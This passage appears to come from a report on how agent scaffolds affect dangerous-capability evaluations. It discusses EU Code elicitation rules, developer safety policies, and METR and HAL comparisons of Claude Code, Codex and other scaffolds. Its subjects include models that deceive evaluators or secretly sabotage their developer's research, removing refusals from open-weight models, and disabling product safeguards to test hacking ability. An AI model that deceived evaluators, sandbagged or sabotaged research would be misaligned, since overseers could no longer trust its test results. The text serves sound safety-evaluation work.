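Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk that the model is under-elicited or deceives evaluators during tests. It lists scaffolding among these techniques, along with tools, computing power, prompts and fine-tuning. It also sets two minimum conditions.

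One condition in Appendix 3.2 is to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves a criminal group that can adapt public hacking agents, the evaluator must be able to adapt them at least as well. The appendix does not quantify these actors' skill or money, so how demanding the condition is depends on the developer's own risk scenario.

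The other is to match the expected use context, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent access to tools. This context includes systems the developer plans or is considering for the model, as well as systems already built around similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells only bare access to its model therefore can't ignore scaffolds just because it doesn't build them. If customers have built hacking agents around its previous model, it should expect them to do the same with the next one.

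The Code defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks at a given time. The state of the art is a stricter standard, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Suppose every large developer tests hacking in a simple loop with a command line, and a university then publishes a scaffold in which the same models do much better. The loop may still be best practice, but the university's scaffold is closer to the state of the art. So a developer can't meet Appendix 3.2 just by pointing out that its competitors use the same scaffold.

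These conditions can require different levels of elicitation. A data analyst with $1,000 could not assemble state-of-the-art elicitation, so for this actor the Code requires more than the claim logically does. A state has private scaffolds and data, so matching it could require more than the published state of the art. The evaluator has to satisfy whichever condition is hardest.

People can disagree about where the forefront is under this definition, since the newest scaffold isn't always the best. The Code's opening principles also allow a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. That exception suits a very weak model, but a low score in a poor scaffold isn't conclusive.

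The Code also covers the time and engineers that elicitation takes. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a budget for finding software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the results. It also directs developers to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Quick automated checks during development don't have to meet these standards. A developer who bases an inability claim only on such checks is relying on evidence that the Code treats as preliminary.

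The Code does let a comparison support a safety claim in one situation. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer", and forgo an independent external evaluation, if the model scores no higher than a safe reference model on light-weight benchmarks and meets other conditions. This comparison could mislead if the new model is better at using memory and subagents but the benchmark scaffold provides neither, because the two models may then get the same score. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a safety margin and by ruling out the exemption when a known difference between the models would foreseeably add to the risk. A careful developer would also compare the two models using the scaffold that suits each one best.

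### What developers and NIST commit to

Most of the large developers have published safety policies that address elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted seven such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The wording of current policies varies a lot.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the EU Code, warns that progress in scaffolds adds uncertainty and treats a one-time elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". This is the right way to read a test, but it makes inability claims harder to support. OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. A lower bound can't do that without a safety margin or other evidence that a better scaffold would not change the result. OpenAI mentions safety margins, and it has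 treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines some of its thresholds by who is using the model or what tools it has. The "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help given to a novice with basic technical training. One form of the "Critical" threshold for hacking covers what "a tool-augmented model" can do without human help. To claim that a model falls short of that threshold, OpenAI has to test it with tools, because a failure without them wouldn't support the claim.

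According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company replaced specific requirements, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation, with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because specific methods become outdated. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version, from July 2026, doesn't mention scaffolds, and mentions elicitation only in the changelog.

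The policy does describe attackers. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and another concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic also commits to publishing its evaluations and reasoning in regular risk reports. A reader can use the attacker descriptions to judge whether a scaffold was good enough, but the policy no longer sets a rule for how good it must be.

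Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". Google DeepMind (2025) explains that its risk assessments start with early-warning evaluations and continue with "comprehensive analyses of model capabilities". An early warning is only useful if the test scaffold reveals a capability before attackers' scaffolds do. But evaluators who promise comprehensive analysis still have to decide whose scaffold to match.

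The most practical advice on attackers comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. This voluntary guideline, in its second public draft, recommends that developers write a threat profile for each kind of misuse, covering the actor, the task and how the harm would occur. The same capability may belong in several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities, and the same set of failures could support an inability claim about the criminals but not about the state.

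For tests of capability, the institute recommends that evaluators maximise performance by adjusting prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. If an attacker could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, it says the evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". For red teams, the draft suggests that the developer can compensate for the gap by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into easier pieces.

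The American approach differs from the EU Code, which requires the evaluator to match the misuse actor. It is easier to follow when no evaluator could match the attacker, such as a state that holds secret vulnerabilities. But nobody has a formula for adjusting for the gap between evaluator and attacker, so a developer may assume a gap too small to change its conclusion. Both approaches are stronger when the developer states the size of the gap and the reason for it before seeing the results.

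### A closed model with a coding agent

Suppose a company keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells both a coding agent and API access, which lets customers' own programs call the model. The company claims that a small criminal group could not use the model to break into a reasonably well-defended network.

The coding agent is part of the expected use, so the evaluators need to include it or an equivalent. But the criminals can also use the API to run the model in any public scaffold or one they write themselves. They can even have the coding agent write one, much as the UK red team did with Codex.

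The standard is therefore the best scaffold for network intrusion that the group could find, adapt or build with its skills and budget. The evaluators might try the company's coding agent and the leading public hacking agents, then spend some time improving whichever does best. The test should include fine-tuning if the company sells it as a service.

The company may object that its monitoring would catch the group long before it succeeded. That could be true, but the evaluators should test it separately because it is a claim about safeguards. Because the company can retest the model and restrict access to it, the inability claim only has to hold until the next test, plus the time the company would need to act on the result.

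### An open-weight model

Now suppose the company publishes the weights and makes the same claim about the same criminals. The company's coding agent is then a much poorer guide to what the criminals could do, because they can remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on hacking tasks and run it in private for as long as they can pay for the computers. Wei and colleagues found that even a small computing budget can help a lot.

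The company can't withdraw the weights later, so the claim has to hold for scaffolds that don't exist yet. The evaluators should start with the best public agent on release day, add the fine-tuning and repeated attempts that the criminals could afford, and leave a margin for future improvements. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines such a margin as a buffer for uncertainty, including the extra time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have.

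A company in this position may prefer a different claim, namely that the model adds little to what criminals can already do with other open models. The institute's draft does focus on added risk of this kind. Although this is a comparison, one shared scaffold isn't the right test for it. A criminal will use each model in the scaffold that suits it, so the relevant quantity is the difference between the models' best scores:

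max *p*ₘ(*S*, *B*) − max *p*ₙ(*S*, *B*)

Each maximum is the best score across all the scaffolds and budgets available to the criminal. If the new model's maximum is much higher than the other, testing it with a scaffold that doesn't bring out its strengths would make the release look harmless. Under OpenAI's scheme, evaluators should label the comparison of these maximums a comparison between systems, because both the model and the scaffold change.

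### A model for internal use only

A company may also use a model only internally, perhaps because testing isn't finished. Outsiders can't reach the model unless they steal it, so the relevant actors are employees, thieves and the model itself.

Safety claims can matter a great deal before a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at the Critical level even during development. The EU Code, by contrast, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, so a developer may use a model internally for some time before testing it to the standard of Appendix 3.2.

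Suppose the company claims that the model could not secretly sabotage its research. The right standard is the most capable scaffold in which staff run the model, including its memory, subagents, permissions and access to code. A public coding agent could be much weaker, and it might lack information that the internal scaffold supplies, such as notes on how the company monitors its systems.

For a claim about malicious employees, the evaluators should assume that an employee can use and modify the internal scaffolds. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic likewise says developers should account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". If theft is plausible, the evaluators also need to consider what scaffold a thief could build. A claim that covers all three actors has to meet the highest of the three standards.

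The wording of a claim can determine the test budget as well as the scaffold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A test that stops after a few dollars of computing provides little evidence about whether a model meets that threshold. To claim that a model falls short, Anthropic would need to run it in the company's best research scaffold with a budget comparable to what the staff cost.

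### Costs and limits of each standard

As a standard, the developer's shipped agent takes the least work to set up and is the easiest for outside evaluators to reproduce. Many people will also use the model through this agent, which is one reason OpenAI asks evaluators to run Codex at a minimum. But the developer would then be setting the standard for its own claim. It has also probably designed the agent for ordinary customers' work, so a failure to break into a network may reflect that design rather than the model's inability.

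The best public agent gives a more independent standard, since rivals and researchers can check whether the evaluator overlooked something better. But it is hard to decide which agent is best. That may change with the task, the model and the month, so the evaluator often has to try several. At $40 an attempt, one pass through 40 tasks costs at most $1,600, but ten attempts at each task in each of five scaffolds could cost $80,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but a university group may not.

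Changing the scaffold often also makes it hard to track progress over time. An evaluator can avoid this by running one fixed scaffold for comparisons and a stronger, regularly updated one for inability claims. The evaluator should keep the two sets of scores separate, because the fixed scaffold will probably become less suitable as models change.

Using the strongest plausible attacker as the standard is the most direct way to assess misuse. It is also the most expensive, because an evaluator may need specialists and months of work to imitate a skilled team. And it is the hardest to check, because other researchers can't easily repeat the test without the scaffold, and publishing the scaffold could help real attackers.

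This standard also has no natural limit, because evaluators can always imagine an attacker with a little more money or one more clever idea for a scaffold. If they had to keep going until no conceivable attacker could do better, they would never finish, and no developer could ever make an inability claim. In practice, they would stop at a convenient point and call the attacker they had reached the strongest plausible one. OpenAI also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate the risk.

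The claim has to set the limit on which teams count. Anthropic restricts its well-resourced team to "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". A developer can be more specific and name the actor's skill, money and time, and the date up to which the claim should hold. If it lacks the resources to imitate a state, it can limit the inability claim to criminals and rely on security and safeguards to protect against states. That claim is weaker, but the evaluators can test it.

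## The developer's own agents as a floor

A shipped agent may be a poor reference standard for a claim about skilled attackers, but it can still serve as a floor, a scaffold that evaluators must run whatever else they try. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the outside groups that test its models' capabilities to use Codex this way, running at least a baseline in the agent that users are likely to rely on and not only in a stripped-down interface to the model.

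One argument for this floor is that customers can run the model in the shipped agent on the day of release without knowing how to build a scaffold. Even the data analyst with $1,000 in the hacking safety case could do this. If the shipped agent does better than the evaluator's own scaffold, the model may fail tasks in the evaluator's scaffold that this analyst could get it to do. An evaluator who hasn't compared the two can't rule this out, and it is the most obvious way for an inability claim to be wrong.

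The other argument is that developers now build models and agents for each other. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimized for coding in Codex, and Codex includes separate instructions for particular models. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse with unfamiliar ones, and an evaluator who writes a scaffold from scratch loses any advantage the pairing provides.

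Codex is also fairly easy for outsiders to run and inspect, because its code is public and it can send requests to any server that supports the same interface.

### What compaction does

OpenAI's main example of what a simpler scaffold can miss is compaction. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex handles a long task:

1. Codex sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request.
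2. The model asks for a tool, for example by writing a shell command. Codex runs the command and adds the request and its output to the text for the next call.
3. The text grows with every command. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its reply. An agent that runs hundreds of commands may fill it.
4. When the token count passes a set limit, Codex calls an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items to replace the conversation. One of these items is encrypted and is meant to preserve the model's understanding of what has happened so far.
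5. Codex continues from the shorter list.

In an early version of Codex, the user had to start compaction by hand. The model then wrote an ordinary summary, and Codex used it in place of the conversation.

When the window is full, a scaffold without compaction has to stop or throw away old text. The basic loop on InterCode-CTF threw text away, showing the model only its last five commands. Losing old text matters on OpenAI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which GPT-5.5 did better with compaction. In several scenarios, the agent must steal a password or other credential from one machine and use it on another. A model that can no longer see the credential may fail the scenario even though it did the hard part. A short puzzle that never fills the window would probably not reveal this fault.

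Each round of compaction can also drop details, such as why an attempted fix failed, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model's release in September 2026. OpenAI therefore added another method to Codex, which lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

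The scaffold called "Codex" changed between May 2026 and that autumn, so an evaluator who used it as the floor in spring may need to run it again. A result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator records the version and settings.

### METR's test of four scaffolds

METR uses two scaffolds for most of its time horizon measurements, ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe. Both are general-purpose, so readers have asked whether agents with far more engineering behind them would do better. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of its existing measurements with new runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex.

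| Model | Scaffold | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Takes an action, sees the result and repeats |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Runs a simple main loop, but can start subagents to search code or plan next steps |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Has subagents advise on, propose and rate actions before each step |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Runs a loop like ReAct's, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files |

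Triframe takes the most steps to choose each action. An advisor subagent suggests a strategy, then several actor subagents propose actions in parallel. Several rater subagents compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general. Claude Code and Codex rely more on long prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

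METR made two small changes to the shipped agents. It added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left, and it retried model requests that timed out. One of the 69 task families in its HCAST set ran without the token messages because of a scoring problem. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in either scaffold, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

After the runs, METR looked for technical faults in the transcripts of tasks on which a shipped agent had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. METR also had a language model scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

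METR compared the scaffolds using bootstrap samples. Each sample imitates a repeat of the experiment by drawing at random from the existing results, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. For each sample, METR recalculated both time horizons and noted which was longer.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5, which suggests Triframe was better, but METR didn't find either difference statistically significant.

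These percentages show how often one scaffold did better, not by how much. They are evidence against the shipped agents being far better on these tasks, but they don't establish that the scaffolds are equivalent. To establish that, METR would need to set in advance how large a shortfall it would tolerate.

The result also depends on which scaffolds METR chose for the comparison. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and the reverse was true for GPT-5. METR therefore compared each shipped agent with the in-house scaffold that seemed to suit the model best. An evaluator with only one in-house scaffold shouldn't assume that its scaffold would do as well.

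### How far the null result goes

METR first worried that the token budget might be limiting scores. It plotted each agent's score at lower budgets, counting any run that hadn't finished within the budget as a failure. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR reran that combination with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a big factor.

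The choice of model is a harder problem. METR tested GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, because it wanted a direct comparison with its Triframe result. It accepts that GPT-5-Codex might be much better in the Codex agent but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. An evaluator who needs a tight upper bound could not ignore a possible doubling.

In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, but less than one hour in Codex, the OpenAI agent it was built for. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR couldn't run all of these on exactly the same tasks. Still, the results suggest that a model may not perform best in its developer's own agent, and that adding compaction may not be enough to make a weak scaffold strong.

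METR also calls its versions of the shipped agents "rough around the edges" and thinks extra prompting, for example to stop the model from giving up early, could moderately improve their results.

Critics say that METR's scaffolds lag behind Claude Code and Codex. They argue that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from these products, so a time horizon measured in another scaffold understates what the best systems can do. In April 2026, some of them also wrote that METR had never tested the products, but they corrected this after a reader pointed to METR's results. METR's staff replied that they had tested both. Before the February comparison, METR had already run Claude Code with two earlier Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement.

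METR had already suggested in February why the products did no better in its test. People mostly use these agents interactively and often check their work, while METR's tasks run without any human input. The mix of tasks probably differs too. If so, both sides can be right, because a programmer who corrects Claude Code every ten minutes may get much more from it than from ReAct, even if the two perform equally well on their own.

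Which evidence is more relevant to an evaluator depends on the harm. METR's result applies more to an agent that has to attack a network on its own, while the critics' experience applies more to a criminal who guides the agent as it works.

METR has since made the dispute easier to settle case by case. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds it may choose for a new model. METR chooses the scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then measures the time horizon on a separate, larger set of tasks to avoid tuning the scaffold on the tasks that produce the final score. But METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which will make scaffolds harder to compare as models improve.

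### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

A very different result came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests AI agents on a range of benchmarks. One of them, CORE-Bench, requires an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. In the hardest version, the agent must install the software the code depends on, run the code, and answer questions about the output.

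HAL had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on this benchmark on equal terms. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a scaffold that used Claude Code and got 78%. The HAL team checked his results and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. The graders had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was almost zero, so the grading program rejected tiny rounding differences. Some questions were also ambiguous, and an answer based on a valid reading could be marked wrong. The team manually accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth because the data it needed was no longer online, which raised the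 score to 95%.

The score rose from 42% to 95%, a gain of about 53 percentage points. The new scaffold, Claude Code, accounted for 36 of those points and the grading corrections for about 18. Attributing the whole gain to Claude Code overstates its effect by about half.

The team corrected the grades only for the Claude Code runs, and the same grading mistakes may have lowered CORE-Agent's score. The published percentages are consistent with CORE-Agent solving 19 of 45 tasks. Even with credit for all eight regraded tasks, it would have solved 27 of the remaining 44, or 61%, which is still 34 percentage points behind Claude Code.

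The change of scaffold had very different effects on other models. These are the scores before any grading corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 looked weaker than Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, when both ran in CORE-Agent, but it scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.1 in Claude Code. A developer who relied on CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, could have concluded that the new model needed no more precautions than the old one.

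*CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's public table of results, lists one run for each of these scores. The nine-point loss for Opus 4.1 is four tasks and could easily be luck. The gain for Opus 4.5 is sixteen tasks, which luck is very unlikely to explain. Claude Code also cost less, about $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169 for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent.

The HAL team isn't sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Neither explanation fits every row of the table. Sonnet 4 gained 14 points although it is older than the 4.5 series, and Opus 4.1, which is newer than Sonnet 4, did worse.

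The distinction matters to an evaluator who wants to build a better scaffold. If the instructions were the problem, any scaffold with fewer of them might perform as well as Claude Code. If the tuning was the reason, only the developer's agent or a close copy would.

METR and HAL each compared Claude Code with another scaffold, both running Opus 4.5. METR found a tie, while HAL found a gap of 36 points. The results probably differ because METR's other scaffold was a simple loop that already worked well for Opus 4.5, while HAL's was designed for consistency across models and had instructions that suited an earlier generation. HAL's tasks may also have contributed, since installing and running other people's code is close to what Claude Code's customers do every day.

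Together, the two results make a good case for using the developer's own agent as a floor. That agent often does no better than a sound scaffold, but running it can reveal that a scaffold is flawed. HAL's team had no particular reason to suspect CORE-Agent until someone tried an alternative, which cost less than $100 to run.

### How a shipped agent can hold a model back

Developers design these agents for customers, and some features that customers want can lower a score in an unattended test.

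One of these is the assumption that a user is present. Bolin explains that Codex keeps running tools until the model writes a message to the user. That message ends the turn, whether it reports a finished job or asks a question, and Codex then waits for a reply. METR saw the effect in its GPT-5 runs, where the model often ended with a short report and an offer of further help, such as saving its changes to the project's history, although nobody was there to accept. METR suspects that the lack of a conversation was unfamiliar to the model and may have hurt its work.

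Newer models handle this better, but not completely. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but it waits for the user before making consequential decisions. In a hacking test, the most important step may be one of those decisions.

Stopping early is a related problem. Codex, for example, ended its run on Lin and colleagues' university network in under 20 minutes. A user would have told it to keep going, and an evaluator can do the same with an automatic reply or an instruction to continue until the budget runs out.

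The to-do lists can also hurt performance. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. METR wonders whether having already ticked off items made the model less likely to go back. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of the queries with an automated script that didn't print the results. An attacker who noticed such habits could correct them with a line or two in the prompt.

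Product restrictions matter more in tests of dangerous capabilities. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched in September refuses advanced security work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit for a vulnerability. Extra safety checks can also pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews it, and in the API they stop the task.

OpenAI tested Astra without production safeguards on two exploit benchmarks, and evaluators who use Codex as the floor need similar access. Switching scaffolds won't prevent refusals by itself, because the model was trained to refuse and can do so in any scaffold.

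The floor should therefore be the shipped agent with these obstacles removed as far as possible. An evaluator might turn off permission requests, reply automatically to questions, allow the full budget and use a version of the model with fewer refusals. Running a few tasks in the unmodified product also makes sense. If the unmodified product does better, one of the changes has probably broken something.

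### Agents that operate a computer

In a computer-use agent, the scaffold typically sends the model a screenshot, turns its reply into clicks and keystrokes, and sends a new screenshot. The scaffold also controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see, which matters in a task with hundreds of steps.

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra compare models more than scaffolds. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. OpenAI also updated its Codex scaffold to make computer use faster. Tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, took about half as long with Astra and the updated scaffold as with Sol in the existing product, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. A faster scaffold alone can raise a score if the test has a time limit, because the agent can take more steps.

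Comparisons across products have a similar problem. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard gives each scaffold's pass rate on 122 tasks with its best-performing model. Codex leads with 25%, compared with 15.8% for Claude Code and 6.6% for Grok CLI. A better model may explain Codex's lead.

The clearest recent comparison of scaffolds on the same model comes from puzzle games, not desktop work. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Like a desktop, the game responds to each action, and the agent has to remember what it has learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

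Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The scaffold mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard scaffold with maximum reasoning.

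OpenAI had found the same weakness with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores on the public games and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so an evaluator who took 7.8% as a measure of Sol's ability would have been relying on a weaker scaffold than ordinary users had.

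These results probably carry over to long desktop tasks that depend on memory, though the effect may differ in size. A desktop agent can write notes to a file or look at the screen again, while a player who forgets a game's rules has to rediscover them. An evaluator making a claim about computer use should at least check that the scaffold preserves reasoning between steps where the developer's product does.

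Product safeguards can also have a large effect on test results. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety, where lower scores are better, Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, an extra check in Codex. Astra scored 2.4% without Auto-review and 1.8% with it. The test measures unsafe behavior, not skill, but an evaluator who left Auto-review on while testing for a harmful capability could mistake a blocked action for an inability to perform it.

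### Agents that outsiders can't see

Developers also have agents they don't sell. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a research scaffold that pursues many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. OpenAI used it to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 sustained campaigns for several days and found credible flaws, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI counted this as evidence that the model was below its Critical threshold for hacking.

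That is better evidence than a failure in Codex would be, because OpenAI made the scaffold for the kind of work the threshold describes. But other researchers can't rerun the test or judge whether the scaffold was good. In the card, OpenAI calls its capability evaluations a lower bound and warns that other scaffolds could bring out more capability.

The same card is less informative about the scaffold used on its cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, where a pass required one success in 16 trials. It failed only the scenario in which the agent has to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. OpenAI lists the result for every scenario but doesn't name the scaffold or mention compaction there. A month later, it reported that compaction improved GPT-5.5's performance on its ranges, but the card doesn't show whether the scaffold in the failed scenario used compaction.

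OpenAI's published scores don't necessarily come from the minimum setup it asks others to use. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through the API, and that results in the product may differ slightly because the prompts and tools are different. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it added instructions similar to some of those in Codex. An outside evaluator who gets a lower score in Codex may therefore have found a real difference between the setups rather than made a mistake.

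OpenAI's staff also use its models as coding agents. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to see how often the model misbehaved. Tasks like these are closer to the company's own use of the model than a public benchmark is. They would also be a good source of tests for a claim that a model can't sabotage its developer's research, as long as the simulation gives the model the same tools and permissions that staff give it.

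Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them about its internal agents. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance". METR treated this as an assumption and didn't verify it. The assurance also doesn't cover tools that help only moderately, or tools whose effect nobody at OpenAI had measured.

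This kind of assurance is still worth asking for because it puts the developer on record. It would be stronger if the developer also ran a sample of the evaluator's tasks in its best internal scaffold and shared the scores. The evaluator could then see how far its own results fell short without access to the scaffold.

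## The best public agents as a standard

Public agents are scaffolds that anyone can download and run with a model of their choice. An attacker can start with the best one and pay for little more than the model's tokens. An evaluator whose scaffold does worse than a free one therefore hasn't matched what even a poorly funded attacker could do. If the evaluator uses a public agent, an outsider who doubts a published failure can also download the same version and repeat the test.

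If the agent is open source, the outsider can read the code too. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents. It includes Codex but not Claude Code, because Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a compiled program. Someone who can read the code can find a fault, such as a time limit that is too short, fix it, and show how much the score changes.

### Open-source agents in late 2026

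Most of these agents still run some version of the ReAct loop. Seven of the 13 that Rombaut studied use it as their main structure, and 11 combine more than one technique. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of scaffold | Examples | What it adds to the basic loop |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | mini-SWE-agent | Only a command line |
| Terminal coding agent | OpenCode, Codex | Dedicated tools for working with files |
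| Agent framework | OpenHands | Subagents, retries and explicit steps for checking the work |
| Evaluation agent | Inspect's react() and deepagent() | Reminders to continue and optional compaction; deepagent() also has subagents, memory and plans |
| Search-based agent | Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent | A way to explore several lines of action and return to an earlier point |

Mini-SWE-agent comes from the team behind SWE-agent, an older coding scaffold. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, uses it for the Bash Only leaderboard, which is meant to compare language models on equal terms, with "no special scaffold structure". Mini-SWE-agent's maintainers make general fixes but don't tune it for higher scores. The leaderboard therefore gives a controlled comparison of models, but a low score is weak evidence of inability.

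OpenHands is much larger. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* describes a complete redesign, made because the original version had a rigid sandbox, scattered settings and little room for extensions. An old score for "OpenHands" may therefore come from a different program than the current one.

Search-based agents can recover from a bad decision by returning to an earlier point. DARS-Agent does this by resetting its environment and replaying every action up to that point, so this too requires a target that the attacker can reset.

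Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the guide to its built-in agents, describes react() as a loop that runs until the model submits an answer. If the model stops using tools, react() prompts it to continue, which helps with the early stopping that spoils some runs in shipped agents. Compaction is off by default in react() but on by default in the more elaborate deepagent(), which also retries up to three times when a content filter blocks a reply. An evaluator who reports only that a model failed "in Inspect" has left out settings that could explain the failure.

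Inspect can also run other people's agents. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package makes Claude Code and Codex available as standard Inspect agents. By May 2026, it also covered Gemini CLI, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (Meridian Labs, 2026). An evaluator can therefore run the same tasks in five or six scaffolds without building a separate test for each.

The connection between Inspect and an outside agent can cause spurious failures. In April 2026, Meridian Labs raised the time limit on Codex's requests to OpenAI from five minutes to an hour. The old limit may have cut off some long replies. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a related fix from October. Before that fix, when an outside agent reached a limit set for that agent, Inspect ended the whole task instead of stopping only the agent.

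### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024, METR published a study of how much post-training and scaffolds improve an agent. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. METR wanted to estimate how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements by the developer or someone who stole the model.

The researchers used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, broken servers, research questions and two simple hacking exercises. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens. They ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which had only a command line and Python. The version without post-training solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved 30%.

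METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold, switching to OpenAI's own format for tool requests and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. The score rose to 38%, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

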